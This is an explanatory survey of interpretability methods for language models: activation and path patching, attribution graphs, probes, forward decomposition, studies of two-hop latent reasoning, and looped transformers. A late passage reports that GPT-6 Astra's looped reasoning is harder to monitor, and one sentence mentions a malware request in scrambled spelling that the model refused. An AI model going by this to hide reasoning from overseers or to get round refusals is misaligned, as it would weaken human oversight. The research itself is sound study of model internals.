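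This procedure tests the link between a state and the output through all routes between them. It doesn't identify which later component used the state, but well-chosen prompts can narrow down what the state contained. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" helps find where the model handles the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt helps find where it represents the language. The procedure can't detect anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a place.

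Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, copying an altered activation into the clean run to see whether the model still gives the right answer. The two directions can give different results. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. Copying the head's clean output into a run on random words doesn't restore "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Copying the neuron's clean output does, because that output already reflects the earlier steps. In the clean run, altering the head, the neuron or either word's embedding stops the model from predicting "Prize".

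If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, the pattern reverses. Restoring one of them brings the answer back, but breaking only one changes nothing because the other still works. The backup heads described earlier behave this way, although they usually make up for only part of the loss.

### Path patching

Activation patching cannot show whether component A affects the output only through component B, or affects it directly while B takes A's output as input and strengthens or cancels A's effect. Path patching separates these two common cases by changing only A's contribution to one chosen receiver.

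The researcher runs both prompts and saves all the activations. The receiver then gets its clean input with only the sender's part exchanged:

input to receiver = h_clean − s_clean + s_altered

where h is the stream that the receiver reads and s is the sender's output. The researcher recomputes the receiver's output from this input, puts it into the clean run, and measures the change in the prediction. If the receiver is the logit itself, this measures the sender's direct effect. *Observable Propagation* (2023) describes the procedure for a single link and then extends it to longer paths.

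| Procedure | What the researcher copies | What stays at its original value | What a change in the output shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, clean into altered | One clean activation | Everything that does not depend on it | The state can help restore the answer |
| Activation patching, altered into clean | One altered activation | Everything that does not depend on it | The answer depends on the state |
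| Path patching | The sender's output, for one receiver only | All other inputs to that receiver | The receiver uses what the sender wrote |

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) applies this to sentences in which a span of years has to end later than it began. Altered prompts have a starting year that ends in 01, so a component that normally favours years after the real starting year now favours any year after 01. The researchers patch only the direct path from the MLP block in layer 10 to the logits to see what that block contributes directly, not through later components. To test whether the attention heads in layer 10 work through this block, they patch two paths from the heads to the block together. One then goes straight to the logits, and the other goes through the MLP block in layer 11 first.

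A researcher can also test a whole explanation this way. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), a hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter for a behaviour. The researcher replaces the values carried along all the other paths. If the behaviour changes substantially, the list is incomplete.

Links between steps are hard to trace because there are so many possible paths. In a model with 64 blocks in a row, a path can go through or skip each block, so there are 2⁶⁴ paths from input to output at a single position. Even confirming a path from a head to an MLP block doesn't show what information the head passed on.

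### How an attribution graph is built

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) calculate the links instead of testing them one at a time, and give readable labels to the units they link. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. The team therefore starts by replacing the MLP blocks with a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate them using many more units, called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognizable concept.

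In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

features at layer ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc × stream at layer ℓ)

imitated MLP output at layer ℓ = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k → ℓ) × features at layer k

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the difference between the real and imitated outputs while penalizing active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

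An imitation with errors this large may give a different answer from the model. So for each prompt, the team adds an error term at every layer and position, equal to the real MLP output minus the imitated one. They also freeze the attention weights and normalization scales at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. They call the result the local replacement model, and it reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt.

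With everything else frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another's input is linear:

edge from s to t = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the activation of feature s. The weight w(s → t) sums the effects of all paths from the output of s to the input of t that go through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads but not through other features. If a "spider" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to an "eight" feature is 1.5, the edge is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Apart from constant terms, a feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold. This is the same repeated attribution used for the toy networks, applied to features instead of layers.

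The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An error node has no incoming edges, so any trace that reaches one ends there.

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The team takes the absolute value of each edge and scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

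B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A² covers paths with two links, A³ covers paths with three, and so on. If "eight" gets 0.8 of its input from "spider", and "spider" gets 0.5 of its input from "webs", this path adds 0.4 to the influence of "webs" on "eight". The team keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Because the formula ignores signs, two strong paths that cancel each other out both count as important.

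Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar features. Finally, they change a group's activations in the real model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Separately, features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote the word "Austin". The graph has a labelled node for Texas, with links leading in and out, even though Texas is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

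The team tested the links by pushing the activations of each group of features below zero. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital and left the "Texas" features mostly unchanged. The two routes are therefore at least partly separate until they meet near the output.

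The researchers then took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland and activated them in place of the "Texas" features, and the model output "Sacramento". A Jacobian lens swap gives the same kind of evidence, but this time the researchers had used the graph to predict which group of features to change and what would follow. Replacements that were not US states needed stronger activation to change the answer.

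The graph also contains direct positive links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine the two-step route with a shortcut.

A single example may be unrepresentative, and annotating one graph by hand can take one or two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model describe and group the features instead. They gave Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, 100 two-step questions about capitals. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. It missed suitable features in two of the other three.

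The annotating model was given each prompt, so it could have inferred "Texas" and looked for features to match. The interventions reduce this concern, because switching a group of features off lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling its activation raised it. This also happened on questions that Gemma initially got wrong, so Gemma may have represented the right state on those questions but too weakly to reach the capital. The same pipeline was much less useful for arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to separate the known steps.

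### Two paths through 36 + 59

The graph for a simple sum shows a method less like a person's. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit exactly. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95.

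Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs features for particular pairs of digits. A feature is active when its input exceeds a threshold, and if the input is the sum of one term for each number, p(x, y) = f(x) + g(y), then

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

Suppose a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both of those inputs are above its threshold, so at least one of the other two must be as well. The feature will then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are not 5. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore needs at least one step between it and the two numbers.

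Interventions mostly supported the two paths. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 weakened the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. However, suppressing the features for 9 gave 91 instead of 92, which would have matched the last digit of 6 + 6. The graph was better at predicting which path would fail than at predicting the new answer.

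When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for its answer contained the same parallel paths as before, with no sign of this procedure.

Another calculation shows how a list of direct contributions can misrepresent a step. To complete "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the model uses features for 4 + 5. These features directly promote the answer "9", but they also activate features that use 9 in the multiplication. If a researcher attributed the logit of "27" minus the logit of "9", the direct contribution of the 4 + 5 features would probably be negative, even though they helped produce 27. The graph shows both effects as separate links.

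The method can also follow links between positions. Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, "rabbit" features were active at the line break, before the second line began, and influenced both the final word and the earlier "like". In 25 other poems, the team chose a word and activated its features at the line break, and the next line ended with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, they can't tell whether the model didn't plan or the transcoder missed the features.

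### How much the graphs leave out

These examples are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the published diagrams show only a small part of the mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues measured coverage more systematically in an 18-layer research model. When the transcoder replaced the MLP blocks, without error terms, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions. The team also scored individual graphs. In one graph, 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output passed only through features, not error nodes. A more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for each node's explained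 inputs, was 80% for the same graph.

The team also tested whether a feature's influence score predicted the effect of removing that feature. The score predicted the effect on the output significantly better than the feature's direct link to the output did. This directly supports following several links back rather than stopping at the first list of contributions. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of removal was 0.72.

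When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each further layer. A graph may therefore be reliable for neighbouring steps but not for a long chain.

Part of the checking is also not fully independent of the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature over a range of layers, they hold the MLP outputs in that range at values calculated from the graph, so direct effects within the range match the graph automatically. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

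Attention causes some of the worst failures. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt" before. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label "(B)" but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Freezing the attention weights makes the links linear, but it also removes any step that works by changing those weights. A known example is the step performed by the S-inhibition heads in the "John gave a bottle of milk to" task.

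Error nodes can hide links between steps. When someone asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also show only active features. If a "can't answer" feature is inactive because another feature suppressed it, that may explain the answer, but the graph does not show it.

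The choice of transcoder can change the number of steps in the graph. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with "Zagreb" and "Croatia", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features. A cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but the per-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features repeatedly strengthening each other. If this also happens in the original model, the merged graph leaves it out.

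### Starting from a concept instead of a word

All these graphs start from an output token's logit and work backwards, so they omit anything the model represents but does not use for that token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes an abusive message. The model may continue the report with "removed", and a graph for that token may not show how the model recognized the abuse.

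Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, builds the same kind of graph but starts from a linear probe. A probe is a direction in the residual stream, in this case the average activation on examples with some property minus the average on examples without it. The probe's score is

score = θ · h

where θ is the direction and h is the stream at one layer. The graph then traces which features raised or lowered this score. The team used probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, each at the layer where its score rose most steeply.

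For every prompt, they compared this concept graph with an ordinary logit graph and removed either the features found in only one graph or those found in both. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. Each cell shows the average score after removal, followed by how often the top next token changed.

| Concept | Score before removal | Concept graph only | Logit graph only | Both graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
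| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3, 0% | 101.8, 100% | 36.5, 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1, 0% | 28.7, 100% | 0.6, 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4, 0% | −20.9, 92% | −11.2, 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8, 25% | 41.8, 100% | 2.9, 67% |

Removing the features found only in the logit graph changed the next token in 92–100% of cases and barely changed the concept score. Removing those found only in the concept graph usually changed the score but not the token. A complete explanation of the next token can therefore miss features that a model needs to represent something else about the text.

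Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing an output use separate mechanisms, but their results support a weaker claim. By their approximate counts, 46% to 60% of the features in each concept graph were also in the logit graph, and removing these shared features affected both the score and the output. The logit graph also had about two to four times as many unshared features as the concept graph, which may partly explain why removing the logit-only features changed the token so reliably.

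The truthfulness results are the least clear. Removing the features found only in the concept graph lowered the score by less than a third and changed the token in a quarter of cases. Removing the shared features lowered the score by 93%. In this model, whatever the truthfulness probe detects seems closely tied to producing the next word.

The reasoning probe should have given positive scores to questions that need several steps, but it gave every test prompt a negative score. Removing features moved the score towards zero, so the pattern of results looks similar, but it is weak evidence about how the model represents reasoning.

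The other model they tested, Llama-3.2-1B, was even smaller. Its truthfulness probe was right 55.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and removing the 11 or so features found only in its concept graph had no measurable effect. For sentiment, the removal moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40, about five times as far from zero, but Palit and colleagues say it correctly reduced the size of a negative score.

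None of the four probes represented an intermediate result such as "Texas". The method could in principle start from a "Texas" direction, which would explain how the model got from Dallas to Texas. Explaining the step from Texas to Austin would still require a graph that starts from the answer.

### Carrying contributions forward

Researchers can also trace credit forwards through the model. The Decomposed Forward Pass, introduced in *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), splits the residual stream into parts, such as one for each prompt token or attention head, and carries each part separately through the remaining layers. It keeps the attention weights, normalization scales and neuron activations fixed at their values from the ordinary run.

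With these values fixed, attention and normalization can act on each part separately, but a neuron has only one activation, which the method must divide. If r is the vector with which the neuron reads the stream and cₘ is part m, then

share of part m = exp(r · cₘ) / sum of exp(r · cⱼ) over all parts j

The shares add up to 1, so the parts add up to the real stream at every layer. A researcher can therefore measure how much each token contributed to a particular direction at a middle layer without training a transcoder.

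However, the exact sum depends on a convention. For example, we can treat layer 2 in the earlier toy networks as a neuron that writes 4 to the logit of "8". In network A it reads "spider", which layer 1 wrote, and in network B it reads "web", which came from the input. In network A, the part from layer 1 matches the neuron's reading vector with strength 1, and the part from the input matches it with strength 0. The formula gives layer 1 a share of e / (e + 1) = 73%, or 2.9 of the 4. In network B the shares are reversed, so layer 1 gets 1.1 even though the neuron did not read its output. Unlike direct logit attribution, the method distinguishes the two networks, but it gives credit across a link that does not exist.

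Hong and colleagues tested the method by masking the tokens it ranked highest. In Llama-2-13B, this lowered the probability of the right answer more than masking the tokens chosen by several gradient and attention methods. When they kept only the highest-ranked tokens, the methods performed about equally well.

Another experiment started from an internal direction, that of a probe for untruthful content. Adding false information to factual questions cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the 30% of tokens that contributed most to the probe's direction raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that scored each token by its own activation. On a second dataset, the earlier method did better with both Qwen2 models. The gains are good evidence that forward tracing can find where an internal signal came from, but the experiment did not examine the steps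 between the tokens and the signal.

### A graph of influences is not a program

Even an accurate attribution graph may not explain how the model gets from one node to the next. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes this objection to attribution graphs, including its own. A full explanation would be a computational graph, which contains the operation at every node, so someone could use it to calculate the output for a given prompt. An attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another on one prompt, so nobody can calculate the output from it without going back to the model.

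Suppose a "spider" feature and a "legs" feature each have an edge of 1 to an "eight" feature, giving it a total input of 2. If the "eight" feature's threshold is 1.5, it is active only when both of the others are. If its threshold is 0.5, either one is enough, so it will also be active when someone asks what spiders eat. The edges are the same in both cases. A researcher can look up the threshold in the transcoder, but the attention weights and error terms come from the original prompt, and the researcher can't tell from the graph what they would be on a different prompt.

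The strength assigned to an edge can also be inaccurate. When an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one position, a gradient through it is close to zero, even though removing the input entirely might shift the head's attention to another position.

The paper nevertheless defends attribution graphs as a basic picture of how information flows through a model, which is enough for some questions. To find out whether "Texas" came between "Dallas" and "Austin", a researcher needs the links and a test of whether changing "Texas" changes the answer, but not the exact function that connects the steps. Predicting the model's answer to an unfamiliar question is harder and would require that function.

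*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tries to get closer to the operations by dividing the model's weights into simple pieces instead of training a substitute for its MLP blocks. Only a few pieces should be necessary on any one input, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output nearly unchanged. The method also covers attention, including computations spread over several heads. So far the researchers have applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, and it does not yet fully meet the removal requirement. When they searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces to remove, the output distribution changed by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

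## Does the model always reach the intermediate step before the answer?

To complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model seems to need to find the performer, John Lennon, before it can find his spouse, Yoko Ono. Researchers call each of these two facts a hop and the entity that connects them, here Lennon, the bridge entity. Because the bridge entity appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, two-hop questions have become a standard way to test whether models take steps in order during a single pass through the layers.

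### Recalling the bridge and using it

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately in Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One of their 45,595 prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge, or intermediate answer, is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the song title and measured the score of the singer's name, then changed the song to "Thriller" and compared the scores. Across the prompts tested this way, the bridge scored higher with the original wording in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

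For the second hop, they altered the activation to raise the singer's score and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in about 60% of cases. Both tests succeeded on the same case about 40% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

The averages are modest evidence for a two-step route. If the two tests were independent, both would succeed in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases, which is roughly the observed rate. But the results varied a lot by question type, and for up to 23% of types, both tests succeeded more than 80% of the time. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

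A later test by some of the same researchers excluded questions whose first entity and answer appear together in training text, because a model could have memorized the pair. The best models still combined the two facts about 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year.

### Hopping too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, asked where in the network each hop happens. They first removed questions that a model could answer with part of the wording missing. For example, a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may not need to identify the performer. They then applied Patchscopes, which makes a model describe one of its own activations, to six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

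When the models answered correctly, the bridge was readable at the end of a phrase such as "the performer of Imagine" in 46–75% of cases, depending on the model. It usually appeared in early layers, and the answer appeared in later layers, at the last position of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge was first readable at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5.

The bridge was readable nearly as often, in 41–78% of cases, when a model had learned both facts but gave the wrong answer. Biran and colleagues suggest that the first hop sometimes finishes too late, after the layers that hold the second fact. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared about three layers later in failures than in correct answers, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier, so timing alone can't explain every failure.

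Back-patching tests this idea by saving the state from a later layer, running the same prompt again, and putting the saved state into an earlier layer at the same position. This lets the model use its early layers again, with no new information. For 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers corrected the answer.

A failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs. The figures are therefore an upper limit on how many failures someone could repair by choosing the layers in advance, and a few of the repairs may be due to luck. The figures are still good evidence that many of the failures don't come from missing knowledge.

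### When the bridge competes with the answer

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) studies a harder word order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold and the bridge is Maria. On 568 such questions about people, Llama 2 7B predicted the correct answer in 52.3% of cases and the bridge in 42.4%. In the other 5.3%, it predicted the first-named person's own relation, such as Mozart's spouse.

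To find out why, they developed a method called logit flow, which extends attribution one step further back. It first scores late neurons by how much each raises the log-probability of the prediction. It then takes the 300 most important attention neurons and measures how strongly earlier MLP neurons activate them. Keeping the scores separate for each layer and token position shows where support for the prediction comes from.

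In the failures, the last position drew more heavily on the late-layer state at "mother". Attention only looks backwards, so that state is identical in the shorter prompt "Mozart's mother is", where the late layers prepare the model to output "Maria". When a head copies the state to the last position at around layer 28, only a few layers remain to find Maria's spouse. Those layers raise the score of "Leopold", but the copied state raises "Maria" more, so the model reaches the intermediate step but outputs it instead of the answer.

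To fix this, Yu and colleagues propose an extra attention step that lets a low layer read states from higher layers. The model runs once, adds what this step retrieves to the low layer's input, and runs again. In a small experiment with sums, a one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy without the extra step and 93.8% with it, about the same as a two-layer transformer (92.5%).

They also added the step to four existing models at layer 6. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B, with similar gains in the others. But they fine-tuned the new part and compared the result with the original models, so some of the gain may come from the training rather than the second pass.

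### How well do recent models do without written reasoning?

The compositionality gap is the share of questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers each hop correctly in isolation. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found that the gap, first documented in GPT-3 models, persists in newer ones.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) made the latest broad measurements in *ImplicitHop*, testing 15 open models in October with reasoning switched off. One set of questions combined up to six real facts, as in the two-hop question "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", and they counted only questions for which the model knew every fact. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12% of questions with four or more facts.

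The same models did far better when the facts were in the prompt, even when the facts used invented names and appeared among 16 decoy chains. They answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly. At six hops, Kimi answered 29% correctly, while the other two were at chance. So the models can combine such facts in one pass, but they do it much less reliably when they also have to retrieve the facts from their weights.

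Models can still fail at two-step questions when the prompt contains every fact they need. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models random graphs of 50–60 points, with every link listed in the prompt. The same three models named a direct neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time. The other 12 models followed the same pattern.

An older and much smaller model seems to do better on long chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on a different dataset. By their counts, when the model knew every fact, it correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions and 41% of both three-hop and four-hop questions. Llama 3 8B is unlikely to reason better than the large models that scored at most 12%. Shortcuts may account for much of the difference, because Detkov and colleagues had removed chains in which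 Wikidata directly links two entities that should be several hops apart. The questions also differ in other ways.

Small models show the same gap. In November 2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains of facts. The models recalled nearly all the individual facts, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions in the first phrasing. Their typical error was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, as Llama 2 7B did with "Maria".

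*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a stricter limit for models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and matched each person with someone born in the same year, then asked for the birth year of one of the matches. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. This limit doesn't hold for every model, since the three that Detkov and colleagues compared answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt stated the facts. But those three models' trouble with graphs suggests that success depends heavily on the type of task.

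### Why the second hop is harder to learn

In real models, it is hard to know which combinations of facts appeared in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented entities. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some facts as part of two-hop questions. It learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in such questions during training. If the second fact had only appeared alone, its accuracy stayed near chance however long it trained.

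The first hop worked in both cases, and the logit lens showed the bridge entity by layer 5. When the researchers replaced the bridge's state with a state for the same entity from an unrelated fact, the model still gave the right answer late in training. The problem was in the upper layers, which never learned to look up a fact about an entity. For a single fact, the lower layers had already found the answer, and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output word.

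When Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and ran them twice, the model answered all types of two-hop question. This supports the explanation behind back-patching, which is that the facts are present in layers the second hop doesn't reach.

Their result may also explain an earlier finding in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), which fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts but sometimes combined an invented fact with a real one, perhaps because the real fact had already appeared as the second hop somewhere in the original training text. These successes are also unusually strong evidence of two-step reasoning, because the models can't have memorized the combined answers.

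### Shortcuts, parallel routes and unused concepts

A model can reach a correct answer in several ways, even when the bridge is readable. Researchers can tell these apart by altering the bridge inside the model and measuring how the answer's logit changes.

| What the model does | What a lens may show | What separates it from steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight from the prompt to the answer | The answer, with or without the bridge | The answer survives a change to the bridge, and may appear even when part of the question is missing |
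| Uses the bridge and another route together | The bridge and the answer, in either order | Removing the bridge takes away only part of the answer's support |
| Forms the bridge but doesn't use it | The bridge before the answer | Changing the bridge leaves the answer's logit as it was |
| Computes the bridge, then the answer | The bridge before the answer | Changing the bridge early changes the answer to match, but changing it after the second hop has no effect |

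The first and third rows can describe the same run, as they did for toy network B, which wrote "spider" but computed "8" directly from "web". In the failures that Biran and colleagues studied, the bridge was often present but the model still gave the wrong answer, which is a more realistic warning about readable concepts.

Parallel routes are harder to rule out because a swap can succeed even when they exist. Suppose "Yoko Ono" gets 3 units of support through "John Lennon" and 2 directly from "Imagine". If a researcher swaps Lennon for another musician, that musician's spouse gets 3 units and outscores Ono's remaining 2, even though two fifths of the original support never went through Lennon. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a direct link of this kind from Dallas to Austin, alongside the route through Texas. To measure how much each route contributes, the researcher has to remove the intermediate step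 without replacing it, see how much of the answer's logit remains, and then block the direct route separately.

A failed swap isn't conclusive either, because a backup route can keep the answer in place even when the model normally uses the bridge.

Liu and colleagues found that the final answer can become readable before the first intermediate step, or bridge. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer was first readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the last position, while the first bridge was first readable at layer 5.6, at the question's subject. On two-hop questions, the bridge came first, at layer 4.6, and the answer followed at layer 10.1. Most earlier studies used two-hop questions, which may be why they found the bridge before the answer.

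The team proposes that early layers recall many related facts at once, at several token positions, and that later attention layers select among them. An early hint of the answer can then guide the selection, and the team's interventions suggest that such hints matter more in weaker models and on longer chains. Patchscopes readings from early layers are noisy, but the reversal remained after the team filtered them. This means that researchers can't infer the order of the steps just from the layers at which words first become readable. An entity can be present before Patchscopes can decode it, so the reversal doesn't prove that the model computed the answer before the bridge.

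### Reasoning in hidden states between tokens

CODI is a training method that replaces written reasoning with a few hidden states. The model feeds its final state at one position back in as the input to the next position. It repeats this several times and then answers. Each repetition passes through all the layers, so an intermediate result can appear in a late layer of one repetition, and the next step can appear in an early layer of the following repetition.

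*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, the 2026 study of repeated polynomials, found every intermediate value in CODI's hidden states on tasks with two or three steps. On longer tasks, it found mainly the later values, so the model seemed to run only part of the calculation.

Lens readings on ordinary maths problems are less clear. An informal analysis of a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B used a problem in which a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then every member recruits 2 more. Over six hidden steps, the logit lens showed the two intermediate results, 8 and 16. A tuned lens also showed 10, which the analysis treated as the final answer. The correct total is 24, so the reading can't show that the model solved the problem.

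In the same analysis, the final answer was also the tuned lens's top word only at odd-numbered steps, but it appeared among the top few words most often at even-numbered steps. The proposed interpretation is that the model alternates between computing and storing. In a separate experiment, overwriting the third and fifth states reduced accuracy considerably, which shows that those states matter but not that they function differently from the others.

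### Models that reuse their layers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it outputs a token. Zhang and colleagues' fix was a small example of this design. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now uses it under the name "recurrent depth", and that OpenAI finds Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

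It is unclear whether looping is responsible. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, argues that stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and need less scratch work. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese report on the dispute, OpenAI's chief scientist said the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is at most twice as deep as in GPT-4. If so, looping has not given these models room for very long hidden calculations within one token.

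In a looped model, each use of a layer is a separate step, so Wang and Reid (2026, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*) treated each use as its own layer when they applied the lens to two open models. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times and is trained so that the state at the end of each loop can be read as an output. Huginn repeats a four-layer core, 16 times in these experiments, and feeds the encoded prompt back in each time.

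A single lens aimed at Ouro's final output showed only punctuation in the first three loops, but using a separate lens for each loop revealed a clear sequence. For "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the first loop showed words such as "boots" and "shoe", and the second showed "Italy", which stayed in the third and fourth. For an easier question about the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" ranked first by the end of the first loop. The answer to 47 + 38 settled only in the fourth loop, although "eighty" had appeared in the second.

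"Italy" was readable on both sides of the boundary between loops, but the lens couldn't carry it across, so the concept did not simply pass from one loop to the next. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop turns its result into a form close to output words, and the next loop works the concept out again. Ouro therefore has a provisional output after every loop and then forms the intermediate concept again, so the two have no single order.

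Huginn kept recomputing its answer rather than storing it. On a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable by the second or third repetition and stayed readable through all 16, as it would if the model had stored the answer. But when Wang and Reid replaced the prompt that Huginn feeds back in with a different one, the output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when they made the change after 12 repetitions. The old answer faded within about two repetitions.

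The lens also produced a false trend. When the researchers used only a few lenses along Huginn's depth, concepts seemed to accumulate from one repetition to the next, because each lens read a state less well the further that state was from the lens's target. The trend disappeared when they added a lens for every repetition.

Looping can give a model the extra steps a task requires. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a small looped model had to determine whether two points in a graph were connected. It succeeded when it had at least as many loops as there were links between the points, but with one loop fewer its accuracy fell to chance. The design forced this limit, because information could cross only one link per loop. On nested logical expressions, which had no such sharp limit, accuracy fell gradually.

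### Reasoning spread over many tokens

Most reasoning models write their intermediate steps as ordinary text. For example, a model asked about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" might write "The performer is John Lennon. His spouse is" and then "Yoko". "Lennon" is part of the input when the model predicts "Yoko", so attribution can assign it a share of the logit. This would be impossible if "Lennon" were represented only in the hidden states.

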